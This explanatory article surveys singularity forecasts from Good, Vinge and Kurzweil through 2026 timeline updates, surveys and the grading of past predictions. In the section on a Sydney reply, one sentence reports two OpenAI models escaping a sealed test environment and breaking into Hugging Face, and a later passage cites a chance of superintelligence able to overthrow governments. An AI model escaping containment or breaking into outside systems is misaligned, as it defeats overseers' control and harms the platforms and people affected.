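# Predictions of a Near-Term Singularity and the Practical Limits of Technology, from Battery Life to Electricity Supply

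## What is the technological singularity, and why do some people think it is near?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. Singularity is also the term for the centre of a black hole in physics and, in mathematics, for a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. In the second half of the twentieth century, writers on technology borrowed the word for a future in which progress seems to grow without limit. The best known of them today, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicts it will happen in 2045.

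The word "singularity" has no settled meaning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) found people using it loosely, for any technological change fast enough to have unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. Chalmers uses it only for an intelligence explosion, the feedback process in which artificial intelligence (AI) builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI.

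### From von Neumann to Good

Accounts of the singularity usually start with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and does not mention intelligent machines.

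The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity, although Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the germ of the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

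Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

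Together, these imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows a lot of time for this, since by "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" he means within decades. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, resource shortages, deliberate prevention and lack of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to do it too. The second premise depends on the method used to create AI. Ordinary reproduction makes intelligent beings but offers no obvious way to make more intelligent ones, whereas engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. The third premise is Good's argument, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate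 increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If every generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one before, the forty-ninth is over 100 times as capable as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total levels off at about 21% above the start. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still finds proportionality plausible because, he argues, the modest gap between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. That example is weak evidence, since the computer had many inventors and built on a century of engineering.

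A related argument concerns speed. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and that the designers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but he thinks the process could carry machines far past human ability before reaching physical limits.

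### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word and the argument together in a 1983 opinion article and then in a much more influential essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the essay, he defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the origin of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running the same experiments at far higher speed would open a comparable gap.

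Vinge named several routes to superhuman intelligence, including large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His evidence was mostly the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged uncertainty about how much computing power would be needed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume. In that case, the computers of the day might have been short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion, and Vinge expected hardware progress to flatten in the early 2000s, with no singularity.

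He added that without superhuman intelligence, accelerating technology would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues from trend lines, whereas Good argues from what an intelligent machine could do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period.

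Kurzweil's simplest model has two quantities, the power of computers at a given price (V) and the accumulated knowledge of how to build them (W). Power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and knowledge grows in proportion to power (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise. As evidence, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

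He expected each method to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as a new method took over. He counted chips as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Moore's law describes their progress. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

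A story Kurzweil told Fortune about the Human Genome Project, a fifteen-year effort, shows how doubling affects a forecast. After seven years the researchers had finished 1%, and critics thought the goal was impossible. But the project was on schedule, because 1% doubled every year reaches 128% after seven more years.

Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first decade of this century counts as 20 years at the old rate, the second as 40, and all ten add up to 20,460, hence his claim of roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. The arithmetic is correct, but the unit is doubtful because "progress" here means the pace of major shifts in method. Anyone can measure calculations per dollar, but deciding which shifts are major is a matter of judgment.

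Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay from the University of Southern California, quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all mental work. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he gave the same year for something narrower, an AI that passes the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, and said it would probably come sooner. He places the singularity in 2045, when he says people will have merged with AI. His figure for the resulting gain varies from a billionfold in the essay's quotation to a millionfold in the October 2025 talk covered by MIT News in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). In September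 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he stood by both years.

Some forecasters are confident about a particular year partly because, under exponential growth, even a large error in the computing power required shifts the date only slightly. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per connection) and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. If his estimate of the brain was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a little over three years, assuming computing power doubled annually. The forecast depends much more on the doubling time. A thousandfold gain takes ten years if power doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years. The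 forecast also depends on software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not be enough, and counted on scientists to copy the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans. Chalmers, writing in 2010, considered software the real bottleneck and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

### Why an exponential has no take-off point

Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that no such phase exists. If something doubles every year and its chart is scaled so that the latest value touches the top, the last year's growth fills the upper half and the previous year's fills the next quarter, so the curve always seems to take off now. If the chart is extended by ten years and rescaled, today's value shrinks to about a thousandth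 of the full height. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, the same growth is a straight line. Kelly concludes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity due that year.

Kurzweil (2006) concedes a good deal in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agrees that the curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and says his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, rather than infinity. He argues that the consequences change along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed; ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, an identical stretch of curve, and the world changed. This is a fair point, but it makes the take-off a threshold in the world, something like "enough computers for everyone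 to be online", rather than a feature of the curve, and no trend line can show where the next threshold lies. Kelly seems to have changed his position too. When a reader of the essay's later republication objected that a sudden change in how things are organised differs from a high rate of growth, a reply that appears to be Kelly's conceded that he had conflated the two.

The objection does not apply to the speed explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, because a curve like that does imply a specific date. Much therefore depends on whether AI only keeps the doubling time constant or shortens it.

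### Three claims that often travel together

People who say the singularity is near may mean that AI will soon match people at mental work, that it will then improve itself quickly, or that the whole material world, including factories, medicine, transport and energy supply, will then change just as fast. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, or accept rapid self-improvement and still expect houses and power stations to look much the same ten years later.

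Good's argument covers the claims about matching people and self-improvement, but it does not by itself support claims about the material world. Chalmers recognized part of this gap. He noted that a runaway gain in one ability, such as programming, spreads only to abilities that rise along with it, and he left open how many do. Believers also disagree about the pace of self-improvement. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished hard take-offs from soft ones, in which the transition takes years and people may argue about when it began and ended.

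Kurzweil makes all three claims. He writes that his law "applies to all of technology", though he says information-based technologies are where it can be measured precisely. His leading examples (computer speed, memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of internet hosts) all involve handling information. In a 2005 review that he republished in October 2026 (Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*), the economist John Quiggin likewise traces Kurzweil's case for superhuman AI to Moore's law.

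The dispute over practical limits is mainly relevant to the claim about the material world. The fact that batteries have improved far more slowly than chips isn't evidence about whether software can out-think a mathematician. Physical limits do affect self-improvement in one way, because AI needs chips and electricity. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of resources such as energy, though he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

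In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Nordmann criticized believers in the singularity for applying Moore's law to nanotechnology, biology and the study of the mind as if it were a law of nature. Nordmann argued that it had held so well in computing partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on it. The industry never denied that physical limits would end it. Gordon Moore himself said in 2005 that it could not hold indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

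One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from a single drop of blood. The amount of data it produces may well grow the way a computer chip's output does. But doctors already have more data than they can use, and using the extra measurements to diagnose disease earlier would take great advances in physiology, pathology and systems biology. Nordmann also compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers. The comparison proves little about acceleration, because a different list of inventions would give a different result, but it is at least about living conditions, as is the claim about the material world.

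Kurzweil had answered the road-map argument before Nordmann made it. In 2001 he quoted an IBM research head who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", and replied that the price of computing had been falling exponentially since the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census, decades before a chip industry existed to set goals. This is a strong answer for computing, but it gives no reason to expect the same curve from technologies that store energy or move heavy objects.

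## How soon do experts expect it?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity." On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the remarks conflict, because the later one places the singularity in the future. He didn't give a date for it, and Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that he told his hosts he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

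He was more definite about what AI would do. He thought that future models, with enough computing power and some kind of feedback loop, could design new chips, nanobots and space elevators, and that the common cold would disappear. He also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, because his confidence that it would go well was "not super-high".

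### A reply from Sydney

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman's July remark within a week. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they use Vinge's two-part definition, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's AI does neither.

Riemer and Peter base their argument about self-improvement on how companies build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns during training, when a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and those numbers stay fixed afterwards. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from the break-in. A smarter model requires another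 training run, with fresh data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. They accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but only within a process that people start.

They also reject the idea that AI could "surpass" people, because it assumes that both can be measured on a single scale. They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from a living body with needs. An AI model has no body and no stake in anything, yet it drafts contracts better than nearly everyone while failing at things any child can do. On this view, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

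The point about fixed models is correct, but defenders of near dates don't need a model that rewrites itself. Good's argument required only a machine that could design a better one. The loop they have in mind involves a whole company, where models that can stay fixed after training write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next model, which then does more of the same work.

It therefore matters how much of the work still needs people. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects figures from the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most heavily went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. The OpenAI figure measures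 spending, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went. At Anthropic, people still led most of the work. But Claude's share has risen quickly, and if it approached 100%, it would matter little that a person had started the process.

The objection about a single ladder works well against vague claims that AI will "overtake" humanity, but less well against forecasts that name particular tasks, because a system without a body can still be better than any person at designing learning algorithms. Uneven abilities could slow the loop if AI systems doing research were very bad at one essential part of the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research speeds up. That assumes the speed-up can begin despite those weaknesses, which a sceptic would question.

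### Forecasts for the next few years

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of runaway progress in AI research in 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The group has changed its dates several times since. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

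On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This was a big change from August, when even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also put a 35–65% chance on the broader Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028.

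Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It used an index that combines scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. Anthropic's internal models gained about 15 points a year on this index until around October 2025, and about 29 a year after that. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

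METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could not explain the speed-up, but it removed the specific evidence for this from the public version. It also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, and stressed how uncertain the guess was.

Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have historically. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to the old rate gives 1.7. With METR's lowest figure of 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.08, which would be hardly any speed-up from AI. If 1.7 is right, though, it is a surprise, because the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's August model, which was the most aggressive.

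The group then tried several ways of getting from 1.7 to a date:

- A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (roughly, its skill in choosing what to try) gives July or September 2027.
- An exponential curve through workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027.
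- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The results agree fairly well, but several of the methods rely on figures from one company, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Self-reports may also be exaggerated, as the group acknowledges. It published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also could not confidently explain why its August model had been wrong.

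Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind around the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

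METR's findings were part of the reason, but Patel also gives much weight to mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. Patel thinks these abilities suit AI research even better. Mathematicians want new concepts at least as much as proofs, whereas an AI company can use any change that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2017 paper that introduced it built on attention, a technique researchers already knew about, and an AI researcher friend of his argues that somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. Persistent machines with a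 wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might find many such combinations.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. That is a good answer for proofs, but it is less secure when extended to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method takes chips and time, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

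In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who uses AI every day at work and objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel partly agreed. He had argued for a year and a half that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less useful, and he still thought it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He predicts that AI research would be automated first, and that other jobs would follow only through the progress this brings.

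Some estimates are higher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real data stays roughly fixed. Better AI would use both so much more efficiently that the feedback would continue through many tenfold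 improvements before fizzling out. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far justifies only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years.

His median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 but thinks a slower route is more likely. Still, by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one was high enough to call for a serious plan.

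### What larger groups expect

All these forecasts come from a handful of people who think about the subject full time and often talk to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a much broader group. Members of its three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer a new set of questions every month. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Alongside them, 58 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

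The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because no one has the authority to decide when this has happened, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, if it does.

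In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Experts' answers imply that AGI becomes more likely than not sometime in the late 2050s. The often-quoted date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance. Multiplying the chances for each year by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

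The panel also rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 (electricity) in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 (agriculture) and an 11% chance of level 10 (the rise of humans). Vinge compared the singularity to the origin of humans, so the 11% is probably the closest LEAP comes to forecasting a singularity by 2040.

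Two later waves give no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on answers from June and July 2026, covers benefits, including economic growth. Supposing that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. Growth of 5% would be remarkable for a rich country, but far short of a runaway transformation of the material world.

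The largest well-known survey of AI researchers is much older. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. It found addresses for 20,066 people, and 2,778 took part, about one in seven. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an early 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts.

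A follow-up to the earlier surveys led by Katja Grace has been slow to appear. Replying to a question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace said that results from 2024 "should be out soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers, released in autumn 2026, favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that they take rapid progress seriously, but it does not indicate when they expect a singularity.

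### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the spread comes from asking about different things.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | A company prefers automated researchers to the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
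| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

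The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only AI research, an occupation whose members are trying to automate it. LEAP's requires AI to succeed in every desk job in the economy, so a single job that proves hard to automate could delay the date for years. Most of LEAP's panel must also agree that it has happened. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's members have to allow for pauses, wars and other disruptions. Someone could therefore consistently believe that AI research will be automated in 2028 and that LEAP's conditions will still be unmet in 2040.

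Some forecasts don't define AGI. In the latest *State of AI Report*, the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions for the coming year, ending with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction, since Benaich did not define AGI. LEAP also has a small problem with its definition. A footnote to the Wave 8 results describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from beating the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks in every occupation.

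Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median answer was 2047 when they were asked about machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they were asked about full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, and it is hard to see why full automation would take another 69 years. Sarma and colleagues also note that different framings of the same milestone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The difference between LEAP's 2047 and 2050 therefore means very little.

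Researchers can also misread the answers. For its first LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented those percentages as the probability of each outcome. But a person who is sure of rapid progress may still expect many colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the report after readers spotted the mistake, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The Wave 8 question about AGI asks for a probability directly, so it does not have this flaw.

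Forecasts may also depend on who answers. People who enter a contest on AI forecasting probably find the subject more important than most people do, and in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of one such group expected human-level AI by 2030. LEAP recruits more widely, and computer scientists made up less than a quarter of its experts in Wave 2. Economists may know more than computer scientists about how slowly firms change, but less about what the newest models can do. But Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

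Commercial interest is a reason to distrust company heads' forecasts, since predicting AGI soon helps to attract money and staff. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that such grand claims are partly marketing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts expect much slower progress than the laboratories' leaders do. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Forecasts also don't always match commercial interests. Erdil works for one of the leading companies and gives later dates than Kokotajlo, who left one and wants them all to pause. Kokotajlo has a different stake, since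 his group's reputation rests on a scenario called *AI 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's evidence because it removed parts of its report.

The dates of the surveys matter a great deal because forecasts can change quickly. LEAP's members answered in spring 2026, before the Millennium Prize result and METR's report on Anthropic, and the 2023 survey is three years old. Within about three months, Kokotajlo brought his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by roughly a year, and Patel brought his date for superintelligence forward by several years. The LEAP panel might not move so fast. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 of a level on Silver's scale. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a LEAP survey from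 between those dates, had already shown them underestimating progress on a hard coding test. Larger changes are possible. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, a period in which ChatGPT came out, the median date moved thirteen years earlier. The same change now would bring LEAP's median for AGI forward to 2037, still about a decade after the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers.

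## How have earlier dated predictions turned out?

Nobody will know for years who was right about AGI, but some forecasters have records long enough to check. Kurzweil has one of the longest. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made hundreds of predictions about the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

### Grading Kurzweil

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked volunteers to grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the grades from the nine volunteers who worked directly with Armstrong, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group from a volunteering website graded more harshly, at 30% and 57%.

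Kurzweil gave himself far better marks. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. That makes 86% correct or essentially correct, a figure others often repeat. The blogger Dan Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, as calling the figure "stunning".

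Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts this as correct because music players, cameras and phones are portable computers. He also predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct partly because people carry phones in their shirt pockets. Because he made his predictions by decade, he counts some as "essentially correct" even though they were still a few years from coming true.

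Allowing Kurzweil's predictions a few extra years is reasonable when judging whether he foresaw the right inventions, but less so when judging his timing. He says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 grades. About half the grades were "false" and 15% "weakly false", while roughly a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers unanimously graded five statements false, all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. They gave their best mark to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue.

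These percentages don't account for how hard each prediction was. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed forecast got half credit. Many of the predictions also aren't independent, because they all assume that chips keep improving. Armstrong still thought that even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

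A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's errors were mostly about hardware and biology, and he did much better on software. In 2020, carbon nanotube chips were still far off. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived, though only in the previous few years. Neural networks had also come into wide use in that time, a prediction the commenter thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed.

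Kurzweil allows for this difference in his theory. In 2010 he wrote that the law of accelerating returns "does not apply to non-information technologies", and gave the example of razors, which had gone from one blade to two and then four but should not be expected to reach eight. This is narrower than his 2001 claim that the law applies to all of technology. But he also holds that a field can become an information technology, and he thought medicine had just done so. He gives no clear test for when a field has become one, so defenders of the law can say that a slow field has not done so yet.

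### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers a much larger group of forecasters. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Two experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

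Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two old jokes about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this: of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

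They also concluded that nobody could tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts, but this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The comparison was apparently based on a column showing how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

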